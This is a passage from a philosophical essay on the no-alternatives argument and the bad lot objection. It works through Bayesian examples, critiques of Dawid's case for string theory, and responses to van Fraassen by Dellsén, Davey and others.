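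That is a large gain from evidence that isn't about H. However, no search of this kind could raise the probability of H above 0.8, because that is its probability when we are certain that few rivals exist.

If the problem is so hard that scientists would find no rival with probability 0.85 even if many existed, the total probability of finding none is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.865. Finding none then raises the probability that few rivals exist only from 0.3 to 0.31, and the probability of H from 0.31 to 0.32. The scientists have again reported that they know of no other explanation, but this time their report barely supports H.

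We often don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose the easier and the harder version are equally probable. When scientists find no rival to H, the probability of H rises from 0.31 to 0.38, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility weakens their argument. The failure to find a rival confirms H, but it may lend more support to the idea that the problem is too complicated for the science of the day.

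### The short form

Hardly anyone who meets a sole explanation has a set of probabilities for how many rivals it has. The odds form of Bayes' theorem makes do with less:

odds of H after the search = odds of H before × P(no rival found if H is true) / P(no rival found if H is false)

In the example, this ratio was 0.76/0.35, or about 2.2, for the easier problem and 0.89/0.85, or about 1.04, for the harder one.

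A hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. If the probability of finding no rival is 0.7 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 when it is false, finding none multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The odds become 3.5 to 4, which is a probability of 0.47. If the probability of finding no rival when the hypothesis is false is 0.65 instead, the ratio is about 1.08 and the probability of the hypothesis rises only to 0.21.

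The top figure can be less than 1, because people sometimes find false rivals to a true hypothesis. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, for example, had a rival in Seeliger's dust hypothesis.

The bottom figure is harder to estimate, and people are more likely to get it wrong. They have to suppose that the hypothesis is false, so that the right explanation, if there is one, is something nobody has mentioned. Then they have to judge how surprising it would be for everyone to have missed it. People who already favor the hypothesis will tend to say "very", because it is hard to imagine what you have overlooked when you are thinking in terms of one theory.

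### When the ratio falls below one

If people are more likely to find no rival when H is false than when it is true, the lack of rivals is evidence *against* H. The theorem rules this out only when its assumptions hold.

Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out the assumption that the number of rivals is independent of how complex the problem is. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. A problem may be hard because any solution has to meet very strict requirements, which few theories will meet. It may also be hard because the data are poor, which leaves many theories open but makes each of them difficult to work out.

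The second kind of link can reverse the result. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy with few rivals or hard with many. In the easy case, H is true with probability 0.5, and scientists find no rival with probability 0.3. In the hard case, the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of H then falls from 0.3 to 0.2 when scientists find no rival, because their failure suggests that the problem is hard, and hard problems have many rivals. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.69, or about 0.58. Every other assumption of the theorem can hold in this example.

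Herzberg proved a more general theorem that does not require independence. As the example shows, a theorem without that assumption needs some other condition. It would be enough if scientists were less likely to find none the more rivals there are, after averaging over how hard the problem might be for each number of rivals. The three-variable version in Hartmann's slides, which leaves out difficulty, has a condition of this kind.

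For a reader judging a particular hypothesis, this means asking whether the obstacle that kept people from finding a rival also made the hypothesis more likely to be wrong. A research group that lacks the instruments to tell several mechanisms apart may propose only one, and it may well be the wrong one.

### Does the proof assume what it sets out to prove?

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, thinks that the conclusion is already hidden in the seemingly harmless assumption that a hypothesis never becomes more probable as its rivals multiply. He speaks for the empiricist, who thinks that only observations of the things a theory is about can support the theory. The number of rivals is not such an observation, so he asks why an empiricist should let it affect the probability of H.

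Dawid and colleagues answer that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the true theory out of all those that fit the data, so the fewer such theories there are, the more likely scientists are to have the true one. Van Basshuysen objects that scientists worked out H, the only hypothesis they have, rather than drawing it at random from a pool. The probability that scientists choose well is also different from the probability that H is true. To infer one from the other, one has to count the scientists' choice of H as evidence for H. That is an argument from authority, and an empiricist who accepts it has already accepted non-empirical evidence.

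One could instead give each of the k theories that fit a probability of 1/k. Hartmann calls this a natural choice, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists have reasons for believing H but know nothing about the unnamed others, so they have poor grounds for treating all the theories alike.

He is right that the theorem can't persuade anyone who rejects its premise, but an empiricist can't reject all of that premise. Suppose she grants that some theory that meets the requirements is adequate, which Dardashti and Hartmann call an innocuous assumption. She must then give H a probability of 1 if she learns that it has no rivals, and less than 1 if she learns that it has twenty and thinks at least one of them has any chance. This follows from the rule that probabilities add up to 1, without any appeal to authority or equal shares. The part of the premise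 she can reasonably reject is the claim that H's probability never rises as the number of rivals goes from one to a million.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, in which some hypotheses become less probable when a rival drops out. Ten hypotheses start with a probability of 0.1 each. The first five imply some background claim, and the other five imply that it is false. Then new data rule out one of the first five. By Bayes' theorem, each of the remaining nine rises to 1/9, or about 0.111, and the background claim falls from 0.5 to 0.444. He then adjusts the probabilities again, arguing that the fall of the background claim should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply it. This leaves those four at 0.0988 each, below their starting probability, and the other five at 0.1235.

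This doesn't work because he has counted the same evidence twice. The background claim became less probable only because the data ruled out a hypothesis that implied it. His final probabilities add up to about 1.01 instead of 1.

A better counterexample questions the assumption that Dardashti and Hartmann call innocuous. The requirements may be mistaken. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, generally expected a theory of light to include the ether. A mistaken requirement can exclude the true theory along with most of the false ones, and the stricter it is, the fewer theories will be left. In a field with such a requirement, a short list of possible theories is a bad sign, and a hypothesis with twenty rivals may be more likely to be right than one with two. The failure to find rivals would then count against the hypothesis.

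### How large is the boost?

Proving that a probability rises doesn't show that it rises enough to matter. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the model can't guarantee more than negligible confirmation, and that Dawid's wider programme for judging theories without experiments therefore can't rely on the argument in this form. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, who devised the argument, had already warned in *Inferring the unconfirmed*, a summary for general readers, that the increase may be substantial or "only a tiny little bit".

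To show how much the result depends on the initial probability that few rivals exist, the following table varies that probability and keeps everything else in the example above the same.

| P(few rivals exist) | P(H) before the search | P(H) after none found, easier problem | P(H) after none found, harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.121 | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.275 | 0.174 |
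| 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.494 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.625 | 0.460 |
| 0.9 | 0.730 | 0.775 | 0.734 |

On the easier problem, the boost is large for people who are unsure whether few or many rivals exist, and small for people who have a firm opinion either way. On the harder problem, it is never more than about 0.01. All ten reasoners satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

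Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, counts evidence of this kind as significant only if it leads to a high probability from a wide range of starting probabilities. He concedes that the no-alternatives argument can't be shown to meet this demanding standard by itself, and thinks it must be combined with a track record of similar theories. Menon had objected that the argument raises a theory's probability significantly only if the starting probabilities are implausibly tuned. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

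Dardashti and Hartmann respond differently to the charge that such evidence is negligible, arguing that even slight evidence may be a reason to keep working on a theory when no better evidence is available. That is sensible advice for planning research, but it does not answer Menon's question of whether the argument can show that a theory is viable.

So Menon is right about the theorem, which establishes the direction of the change but not its size. That doesn't make the boost negligible in any particular case. Someone who can defend a ratio of 3.5 has good evidence, but she has to defend it with facts about the search, which the theorem doesn't supply.

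### When nobody can find a reason

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, apply the same mathematics to the failure to find a good argument *for* a claim. Let Y now be the number of good arguments for the claim that exist, including undiscovered ones. As Y increases, the claim becomes more probable, and people become less likely to have found no good argument for it. One of these two tendencies is now reversed, so every term in the sum is zero or negative, and the failure lowers the probability of the claim.

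For example, suppose good arguments for a claim are as likely to exist as not. If they exist, the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, and there is a 0.4 probability that nobody has found any of them. If none exist, the claim has a 0.2 probability of being true. The probability of the claim is then 0.45 at first, and falls to 0.34 on learning that nobody has found a good argument.

The obvious difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim. If a lack of arguments for God's existence is evidence against it, a lack of arguments against God's existence should be evidence for it. Eva and Hartmann accept that this strongly restricts the argument, and that someone who counts only one of these failures is ignoring relevant evidence. They reply that in some situations only the arguments in favour matter. They cite the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that we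 normally prove that green goblins don't exist just by observing that there is no good reason to think they do. Menon denies that the analogy with the no alternatives argument holds.

Hanson's special rule for claims about existence may not be necessary. A person who has found no good argument on either side can ask how probable that situation would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. If green goblins existed, somebody would probably have produced decent evidence of one by now, whereas there is little reason to expect a proof of their absence if they don't exist. The ratio of the first probability to the second is therefore well below one for goblins. For other claims, the lack of a good argument in favor and the lack of one against may cancel out.

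Both results can apply to the same sole explanation. Maxwell had independent support for molecules, such as Joule's experiments on heat. Suppose instead that people have looked for independent support for a hypothesis and found none, and that this failure is 0.4 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Suppose also that nobody has found a rival, which is 3.5 times as probable if the hypothesis is true, as before. If the two failures are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, the ratios multiply to 1.4. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2 then rises to 0.26, rather than the 0.47 it would reach if we counted only the absence of rivals.

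## Checking how well rivals were looked for

The ratio of 3.5 depended on an 80 per cent chance that people would find a rival if the hypothesis were false, which is called the search strength. When the search strength was only 35 per cent, finding no rival hardly changed the hypothesis's probability.

Authors who write that there is no other explanation rarely describe how anyone looked for one. Readers have to infer this from how the people involved spent their time and what would have happened to a rival explanation if one of them had found it.

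### A search by ten groups

Suppose a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.2, and ten research groups independently look for a rival. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of finding one if H is false, and a 3.5 per cent chance of proposing a wrong one that fits the data for now if H is true. The probability that all ten find nothing is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35, if H is false, and 0.965^10, or about 0.70, if H is true. The table starts with this search and then varies it.

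| The search | P(none found if H is true) | P(none found if H is false) | Ratio | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent groups | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Twenty independent groups | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Ten groups, but journals reject half of all rivals | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Ten groups that make a fifth of the effort | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Ten groups that may share a blind spot | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
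| Twenty groups that may share a blind spot | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

Journals that reject good and bad rivals alike, or a lack of time or money, make failure more likely whether or not H is true, which pushes the ratio towards 1. In the last two rows, if H is false, there is an even chance that all the groups share an assumption that keeps them from finding the right explanation, so they can come up only with wrong rivals.

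The individual chances are invented, but a shared blind spot limits the ratio whatever they are, because groups that have it would report the same failures whether H was true or false. If the probability of a blind spot is one half, the ratio can't rise above 2 however many groups join the search, and the probability of H can't rise above one third. If the probability of a blind spot is one quarter, the ratio can't rise above 4. So even when hundreds of people have looked for a rival, it matters whether they all had the same training.

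### The search for another unified theory

General relativity describes gravity, and the Standard Model of particle physics describes the other three known forces. Attempts to extend the Standard Model to gravity produce infinities that physicists can't get rid of. String theory, which also covers gravity, replaces point-like particles with tiny strings whose different vibrations appear to us as different particles. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* describes difficulties that both supporters and critics acknowledge. A direct test would need energies several orders of magnitude beyond those of any accelerator. The theory also has about 10^500 possible solutions, and nobody knows which one corresponds to our universe.

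Many string theorists trust the theory anyway, and Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, defended their reasons in his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. In a 2014 interview with Richard Marshall, he said string theory is the only theory that combines what physicists know about particles with what they know about gravity. When Dawid restated the argument in 2017, string theory had been a well-established approach for more than three decades. His general premise is that scientists "have looked intensely and for a considerable time" for alternatives and found none.

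Dawid also names the obvious competing explanation for the lack of rivals, that scientists "just have not been diligent or clever enough". His main answer relies on the track record of earlier theories. His other answer is that string theory has solved problems it wasn't built to solve, such as explaining the laws of black-hole entropy. If there are far fewer possible theories than problems, each theory has to solve several problems, so he takes the unexpected solutions as a sign that few theories are possible.

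Dawid concedes that the problems may have a deeper connection that has nothing to do with strings. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, replies that the only way to find out is to build different theories that include the deeper principle and see whether they solve the same problems. Oriti, who works on quantum gravity himself, is asking physicists to look for rivals to string theory, and how well they have done that so far is in doubt.

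The three decades that physicists spent working on string theory shouldn't be counted as time spent looking for rivals to it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), a review with the same title as Dawid's book, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit recalls that string theorists got at least half of the new jobs in the field around 2000. A physicist with such a job might come across a rival, but nobody was paying her to look for one. For those years, the row for groups that make a fifth of the effort may be closer to the truth than the first row. Woit puts string theorists' share of new jobs in the United States at 9 per cent for the two years before his review. The lower share doesn't show that the search for rivals had become stronger, because many of the other jobs went to people who weren't looking for a unified theory either.

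### Woit's objection

Woit calls the lack of alternatives the best argument for string theory, but he doesn't think it is a good one. He writes that in science "there always are unsuccessful ideas with no good alternatives" until somebody has a better idea. In *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014), his reply to Dawid's interview, he adds that scientists stuck on a hard problem are always in this position. If he is right, people working on a hard problem are very likely to find no good rival even to a false theory, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the theory is true.

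Dawid and Woit also disagree about the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012. Dawid counts physicists' confidence in it before the discovery as a success for his argument. Woit answers that there were plenty of alternatives, including supersymmetric models and technicolor, a theory without an elementary Higgs particle. He says physicists were confident because of the huge amount of indirect evidence from tests of the Standard Model. But the general mechanism Dawid has in mind left open whether the particle was elementary and whether supersymmetry was involved, so at least some of Woit's alternatives look to him like versions of the same hypothesis.

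Oriti's objection seems to contradict Woit's, but both can be right. Woit says that hard problems always leave people with no good alternatives. Oriti says that no whole community that looked for long enough has ever come up with only one explanation, but he is counting every alternative, including the half-finished and the unpopular, while Woit means only the good ones.

### Requirements that exclude rivals

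Loop quantum gravity is the obvious candidate for a rival to string theory, but Dawid doesn't count it because it doesn't unify gravity with the other forces. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, answers that every claim to have no alternative depends on assumptions that may be false. He reports that supporters of loop quantum gravity, under their own assumptions, call their theory the only game in town. If the two theories are incompatible, a neutral reader can't give both a high probability on these grounds.

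The requirements a rival must meet can also come from the theory being tested. In the comments on Backreaction's *Book Review* (2015), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's review of Dawid's book, the string theorist Luboš Motl claimed that physicists had shown, though not with complete rigour, that only theories linked to string theory are viable. That is a much stronger claim than that nobody has found a rival, and a reader asked him for references. Another commenter replied with a list of fifteen things that supposedly only string theory does. One was that it naturally includes supersymmetry, which nobody has observed in nature. Hossenfelder answered that other approaches could do several of the things on the list. If a list includes enough of one theory's features, no other theory will have them all.

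A requirement can be strict and still be legitimate. Cabrera defends this one by arguing that physicists have pursued unification since the beginning and have often succeeded. The book's generally sympathetic reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rightly asks how restrictive the constraints are and how their supporters justify them.

Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the right theory of quantum gravity must unify all the forces. String theory does unify them, so if the requirement is wrong, string theory is wrong too, and its probability can't be higher than 0.5. Suppose also that string theory's probability is 0.2 if the requirement is right, and that a strong search raises this to 0.47. Its overall probability then rises only from 0.10 to about 0.23. Even this assumes that the search doesn't affect our confidence in the requirement, though repeated failure to find satisfactory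 theories that meet it would give us some reason to doubt it.

### Is the evidence only sociological?

In the review itself, Hossenfelder objects that the no-alternatives argument is "explicitly sociological" because it rests on the observation that a large research area attracts much funding and many young people, although Dawid had said in his introduction that he would leave sociology aside. She compares science to natural selection, in which new theories are the variations and experiments determine which ones survive. Arguments like Dawid's determine which theories get tested, but without experiments nobody can tell whether they do this well.

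Dawid replied in the comments that his evidence is an observation about research, namely whether scientists who look for alternatives find any. He accepted that social pressures can affect how well people use such evidence, but said that physicists also disagree about how to interpret experimental data, and nobody concludes that experiments are merely sociological. He added that if social pressures had often suppressed promising theories, most of the theories that scientists trusted for lack of alternatives would have failed.

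Hossenfelder asked what evidence he had that social dynamics played no role. To trust his claims, she told another commenter, one would have to know how large the errors from social effects are.

Dawid is right that a fact about scientists can be evidence about a theory, as the previous section's theorem shows. But how much this evidence is worth depends on the size of the errors, which Hossenfelder asks about. In the table, ten independent groups raise H to 0.33, while ten groups that make a fifth of the effort raise it to 0.22, even though all of them truthfully report that they found nothing. We can infer the size of today's errors from the success of earlier theories only if physicists had similar incentives when they searched for rivals to those theories.

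Woit had asked for something similar. He agrees that physicists need ways to judge ideas when experiments are out of reach. But he wants rigorous protections against wishful thinking and groupthink, and he finds none in Dawid's proposal.

### Oriti's call for more theories

Oriti starts from what he calls the principle of proliferation, under which scientists should construct as many alternatives to the dominant theory as possible, however well supported it is, and test the whole set instead of one theory by itself. They must develop the alternatives, not just tolerate or sketch them, until these could replace the dominant theory if they turned out to fit better.

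Oriti sees only two ways for a theory to end up without alternatives before anyone has tested it. One is by definition, when scientists demand so much of a rival that only one theory qualifies. The other is by comparison, when they drop the alternatives as less developed or less promising. But a young theory with a few supporters will naturally have fewer results than one with a large community behind it. Oriti suggests that a fair comparison might look at how much progress each theory has made for the time, people and money spent on it. He also thinks that professional science has become more conservative, partly because of how it distributes funding, so modern communities may explore alternatives less well than earlier ones did.

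His most interesting objection is that the lack of alternatives results from earlier judgements, so it can't support the theory again. If physicists rejected five rivals for good reasons, those reasons already count in the theory's favour, and adding a bonus because no rivals are left counts them twice. This is a serious risk, but the argument still has some force when people have searched hard and found no rivals to reject, because their failure is new information.

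Oriti also imagines a new phenomenon with only one proposed explanation so far. The argument would seem to make this explanation a little more probable, then less probable as soon as others appear, before anyone has tested anything, which he finds unconvincing. But nobody has searched for rivals yet, so their absence is almost equally likely whether the explanation is right or wrong, and should raise its probability by almost nothing.

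Finding a rival after a real search should lower a hypothesis's probability. If finding none would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.47, finding one must lower it, in this case to about 0.09. With the weaker search, finding none would raise it only to 0.21, and finding one would lower it to 0.18. Dawid accepts this, and told Marshall that discovering an alternative to string theory would reduce our trust in string theory.

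Oriti fears that in practice the argument strengthens whatever consensus already exists. Woit reports that at a string theory conference in 2014, the physicist David Gross told the audience to read Dawid's book to learn how to defend their work as science. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) also predicts that string theorists will find Dawid's arguments attractive as a justification of the theory's dominance, because the arguments seem objective. When a theory has no alternatives, Oriti's response is to call for "more proliferation" of theories.

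Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, replies to critics that his view is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. This follows from his own premise, since failing to find rivals is weak evidence unless people have been trying to find them. But then a community that hasn't followed Oriti's advice has little right to use Dawid's argument.

### Reasons to pursue and reasons to believe

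Cabrera thinks both sides of the string theory dispute have confused whether a theory is worth believing with whether it is worth working on. Philosophers place the first question in the context of justification and the second in the context of pursuit, a term from the philosopher Larry Laudan.

It can be reasonable to investigate a hypothesis without believing it. A scientist can sensibly investigate ten incompatible hypotheses at once, but not believe them all. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was inconsistent, so it couldn't be true as it stood, yet it was reasonable for physicists to work on it. Low cost is a good reason to choose one project over another, but it doesn't make a theory more likely to be true.

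Cabrera grants that a lack of rivals can make a theory more probable, but he doubts that it will often be enough for knowledge. He thinks it is a much better reason to pursue a theory than to claim to know it is true. If there is only one live candidate, and no compelling reason to think the phenomenon lacks an explanation, further work may solve the candidate's problems or point towards a different solution. A theory with rivals can also be worth pursuing, so if loop quantum gravity is in about as good a position as string theory, researchers have reason to pursue both.

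Much of the dispute disappears if the only-game-in-town argument is read as an argument for pursuing string theory. The strongest version Woit has heard, from Edward Witten and other theorists, is that ideas that extend our best theories without obvious inconsistency are rare and deserve a lot of attention, and that string theorists would turn to a more promising idea if they saw one. Woit takes this argument seriously. Lee Smolin, another prominent critic, also grants that string theory is worth studying. Smolin's main complaint, as Cabrera reads him, is that it gets too much of the attention.

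But Dawid doesn't accept this solution. Cabrera reports that at a 2015 conference in Munich, Dawid called his arguments reasons to believe, not only reasons to pursue. In his 2017 paper, Dawid argues that purely strategic reasons often conflict, since developing an existing theory may be more efficient but starting afresh may be more productive. He also argues that such reasons make sense only if all the candidates are about equally promising. So he thinks the strongest reason to work on a theory is evidence that it is likely to succeed. He adds that in a field whose purpose is knowledge, a well-founded probability is valuable in itself. For example, it is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody can ever prove it.

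Dawid is right that we still have to ask how far to believe a sole explanation, and the case for pursuing it doesn't answer that question. It can be worth working on even at a probability of 0.05, because there is nothing else to develop. How far we should believe it depends on its prior probability and on the strength of the search for rivals. The case for pursuit also doesn't show that everyone should work on the same theory. If nine groups are already developing it, the tenth may do more good by looking for a rival.

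Confusing the two questions does the most harm over time. Suppose a field has only one theory and so, reasonably, puts nearly all its people to work on it. Twenty years later no rival has appeared, and somebody cites that as evidence for the theory. That evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because working on the theory left few people to look for rivals.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that the state of experiments strongly influences which models physicists choose to work on. High-energy physicists now favour models that are radically new or that they can test immediately. They can't test string theory immediately. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) proposes a "virtue-economic" account of what makes an idea worth pursuing.

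*The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers the case for believing superdeterminism, the proposal that the settings physicists choose in quantum experiments are correlated in advance with the particles they measure. Its supporters could in principle defend it with a no-alternatives argument, as string theorists did for string theory, but superdeterminism is far from the only viable path to a theory of everything. Unlike string theorists, its supporters also haven't yet made clear what their theory would achieve, so nobody can say what a rival would have to achieve.

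### A checklist for the search

| What to check | The number it changes |
|---|---|
| How many people looked for a rival, and for how long? Leave out time they spent developing the hypothesis. | The probability of finding no rival if the hypothesis is false. More searching lowers it. |
| Did they have different training and assumptions? | The highest possible ratio, which is 1 divided by the probability of a shared blind spot. |
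| Could someone with a rival have got funding and published it? | Both probabilities of finding no rival. Obstacles raise them and push the ratio towards 1. |
| Does a rival have to meet a requirement that may be wrong? | The highest possible probability of a hypothesis that depends on the requirement, which is the probability that the requirement is right. |
| Did anyone propose a rival that others set aside as undeveloped? | The evidence itself. If it counts as a rival, the search succeeded, and the ratio is below 1 whenever finding none would have put it above 1. |
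| Did evidence against earlier rivals already raise the hypothesis's probability? | The prior. Count that evidence there and not again in the ratio. |
| Does the author want readers to believe the hypothesis or to work on it? | The probability it has to reach, which can be far lower for work than for belief. |

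## Leaving room for explanations nobody has thought of

Even a long, independent and well-funded search for rivals can miss the right explanation. Anyone judging a sole explanation therefore has to decide how probable it is that the truth is something nobody has proposed, and the sole explanation gets the remaining probability.

Many people reason as if the catch-all had a probability of zero, though few would say that it does. Suppose a researcher gives her hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and the catch-all 0.05. An experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 0.001 if her hypothesis is true and, by her estimate, 0.1 if it is false. The odds on her hypothesis fall from 19:1 to 0.19:1, so its probability drops to about 0.16. If she had left out the catch-all, her hypothesis would have started at 1 and stayed there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. She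 would have to call the result a fluke, however often it recurred.

She would also have a problem when somebody thought of a rival, because her probabilities would already add up to 1 without it. To give the rival a probability, she would have to repair her credences, and Kukla found no valid rule for doing that. If she had included a catch-all, she could take the rival's probability from it.

### The best of a bad lot

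Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, used the missing explanations to make a famous objection to inference to the best explanation. Scientists can compare only the theories that people have formulated, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". Believing a theory means at least thinking it more likely true than not. A comparison can show that a theory beats the others on the list, but believing it also requires the premise that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.6, the best theory on the list can't have more than 0.4, even if it is far ahead of the others.

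Some philosophers would defend this premise by saying that people have a talent for finding the right hypotheses. To those who attribute the talent to evolution, van Fraassen replies that evolution selected for what worked in the past, which doesn't make our new theories more likely to be true. Alvin Plantinga suggested that God adapted us to guess well. Van Fraassen allows that God might have made us good at telling love from lust, but says that this skill may not extend to judging theories about quarks.

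Others say that scientists have to choose from the theories they have. Van Fraassen answers that scientists may have to act on one of those theories, but nothing can force them to believe it. He imagines a princess who must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. Her choice shows only that she thought her door at least as likely as an average one to lead to freedom, and it doesn't show even that if there may be a tiger behind every door.

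He then argues for a stronger conclusion, much less convincingly. Many theories, most of which nobody has formulated, would explain our evidence at least as well as our best theory does. They contradict one another, so most of them are false. We know nothing else that bears on whether ours is true, so we should treat it as a random member of this class, and therefore as probably false. This argument divides the probability equally among the theories, though one of them might deserve most of it. Van Basshuysen made this complaint in another context. Van Fraassen admits that he thinks he knows what is wrong with the argument, and offers it only as a criticism of inference to the best explanation on its own terms. The bad lot objection doesn't depend on this argument.

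### A lot of one

The objection is strongest when the lot contains a single hypothesis, H. Comparing five candidates at least gives a reason to prefer one to the other four, but a lone candidate has no rivals to be compared with. The extra premise, that the truth is more likely than not to be in the lot, then amounts to the claim that H is more likely than not to be true, which is what the inference was supposed to establish.

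The philosopher David Armstrong came close to arguing this way. He held that laws of nature are the best explanation of the regularities we observe, and he challenged doubters to "produce a better, or equally good, explanation". Van Fraassen calls the passage a "very cavalier little paragraph". If nobody meets the challenge, we have learned only that nobody has a rival explanation to offer.

In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, an essay on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a town of a million people. There are almost no clues, and a detective suggests Mortimer Snodgrass as a suspect for no particular reason. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. Mortimer has brown hair, and the police conclude that he did it. If a quarter of the town has brown hair, the witness's report raises the probability that Mortimer is the killer from one in a million to four in a million.

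Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If one of a billion boxes holds a diamond, about 27 bits narrow the search to ten boxes, and only 4 more give better than even odds of picking the right one. So a hypothesis needs most of its evidence just to be worth mentioning. A reader who meets a sole explanation should ask what led its author to it. If it was merely the first idea that came up, most of the probability still belongs to alternatives nobody has considered.

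### Is the objection a mistake?

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén rejects three attempts to dismiss the objection without changing the inference.

Lipton first proposed comparing a hypothesis with its own denial, since one of the two must be true and the comparison is therefore sure to include the truth. But if we judge the two as explanations, any hypothesis that explains the evidence wins automatically. Suppose you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A break-in would explain all this, while "there was no break-in" explains none of it. Lipton also suggested comparing the denial with a more specific version of the hypothesis, such as a break-in at a particular time, but Dellsén points out that this is no easier. For a sole explanation, the denial is the catch-all, so the catch-all will lose every such comparison,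 even when it is probably true.

Lipton's other reply starts from something his critics grant, that scientists are good at ranking theories. He argued that they could be good at this only if their background theories were mostly true. Since they got those background theories by thinking up theories and ranking them, they must also be good at thinking up true ones. Dellsén thinks this confuses ranking theories by the evidence with ranking them by how close they are to the truth. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents drift, geologists could reasonably rank his theory below the view that they stay put, given what they then believed about the Earth. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, compares such scientists to a logician who reasons perfectly from false premises.

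Lipton has a point about fields in which people know a lot. A mechanic who understands engines will usually have the real fault among her first few ideas. That is a reason to give the catch-all a low probability when she makes the list, but not to leave it out.

Jonah Schupbach gives the third reply, arguing that we shouldn't blame a form of inference for bad inputs, any more than we blame deduction when somebody starts from false premises. Dellsén answers with an example adapted from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. He concludes that it was a prank. He is right about what he heard and right that a prank is the best of the three explanations, so both of his premises are true, but his conclusion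 is very improbable because he hasn't thought of a mouse. Deduction is different, since a valid deduction can't go from true premises to a false conclusion.

Schupbach might insist that we judge the inference only on the assumption that the lot of explanations we are considering contains the true one. Dellsén replies that by this standard we should trust a source whose earlier hypotheses have all turned out false, simply because its latest is the only one left. The problem is worse when H is the only explanation in the lot, because assuming that the lot contains the truth then means assuming that H is true.

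Other philosophers accept the objection and change the inference, often by requiring that the best explanation also be good enough. This would exclude the living cheese, but not a plausible falsehood. As Dellsén observes, scientists who accepted a theory that later failed must have thought it good enough at the time. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity, and nobody formulated the chromosome theory until the early twentieth. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has built a general argument on cases like these.

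He proposes that an explanation earns belief through a long process he calls explanatory consolidation. Scientists gather evidence that other theories would struggle to explain equally well, and they repeatedly try and fail to find a better theory. Before that, the best available explanation may still be a sensible working hypothesis. Scientists start by giving the catch-all a high probability and lower it as they acquire reasons to.

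### Davey's stricter rule

Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, tries to rescue the inference by making people wait longer before they use it. He imagines waking up to a horrible mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is on bad terms with one of them and immediately blames him, too angry to consider that the other might have done it. His hypothesis is plausible and has no rival yet, so a rule that let him believe the best explanation he had thought of would let him believe this one, though he has no good evidence for it.

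Davey calls this an easy bad lot, because a calmer person would have thought of the other roommate. To fix this, he requires a justified belief that the hypothesis is the best of all the *easily available* explanations. These include explanations a person would think of after a little reflection, find in a textbook at hand, or hear from a friend who knows the subject.

There are also hard bad lots, in which everyone has been careful and belief still isn't justified. Suppose an explorer looks for Bigfoot in a large forest that even experts know very little about. She searches day and night, in summer and winter, and leaves hidden cameras. Eventually the best available explanation of her failure is that there is no Bigfoot there. But she keeps finding things in the forest that she didn't expect, and she can't rule out that its animals are unusually good at avoiding people. So Davey adds a second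 requirement, that the explorer also be justified in believing her explanation would remain the best one available if scientific inquiry freely continued.

Sometimes an experiment can rule out a whole class of explanations at once. Davey borrows this idea from Deborah Mayo, who points out that a detective can establish that the killer wasn't over six feet tall without investigating every tall person. Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He argued that if anything outside the liquid were causing it, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern, and he found no coordination. That counted against every outside cause, whether or not anybody had thought of it. This is the most useful part of the answer to van Fraassen, because it lowers the probability of the catch-all with evidence about the particles and doesn't depend on how many physicists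 had been looking for rivals.

Davey's rule largely meets van Fraassen's demand. Van Fraassen said that believing the best explanation requires a prior belief about theories outside the list of those considered, and Davey makes such a belief a condition of using the inference. Davey admits that evidence strong enough to meet this condition may be strong enough to support the hypothesis directly, which would make the inference redundant.

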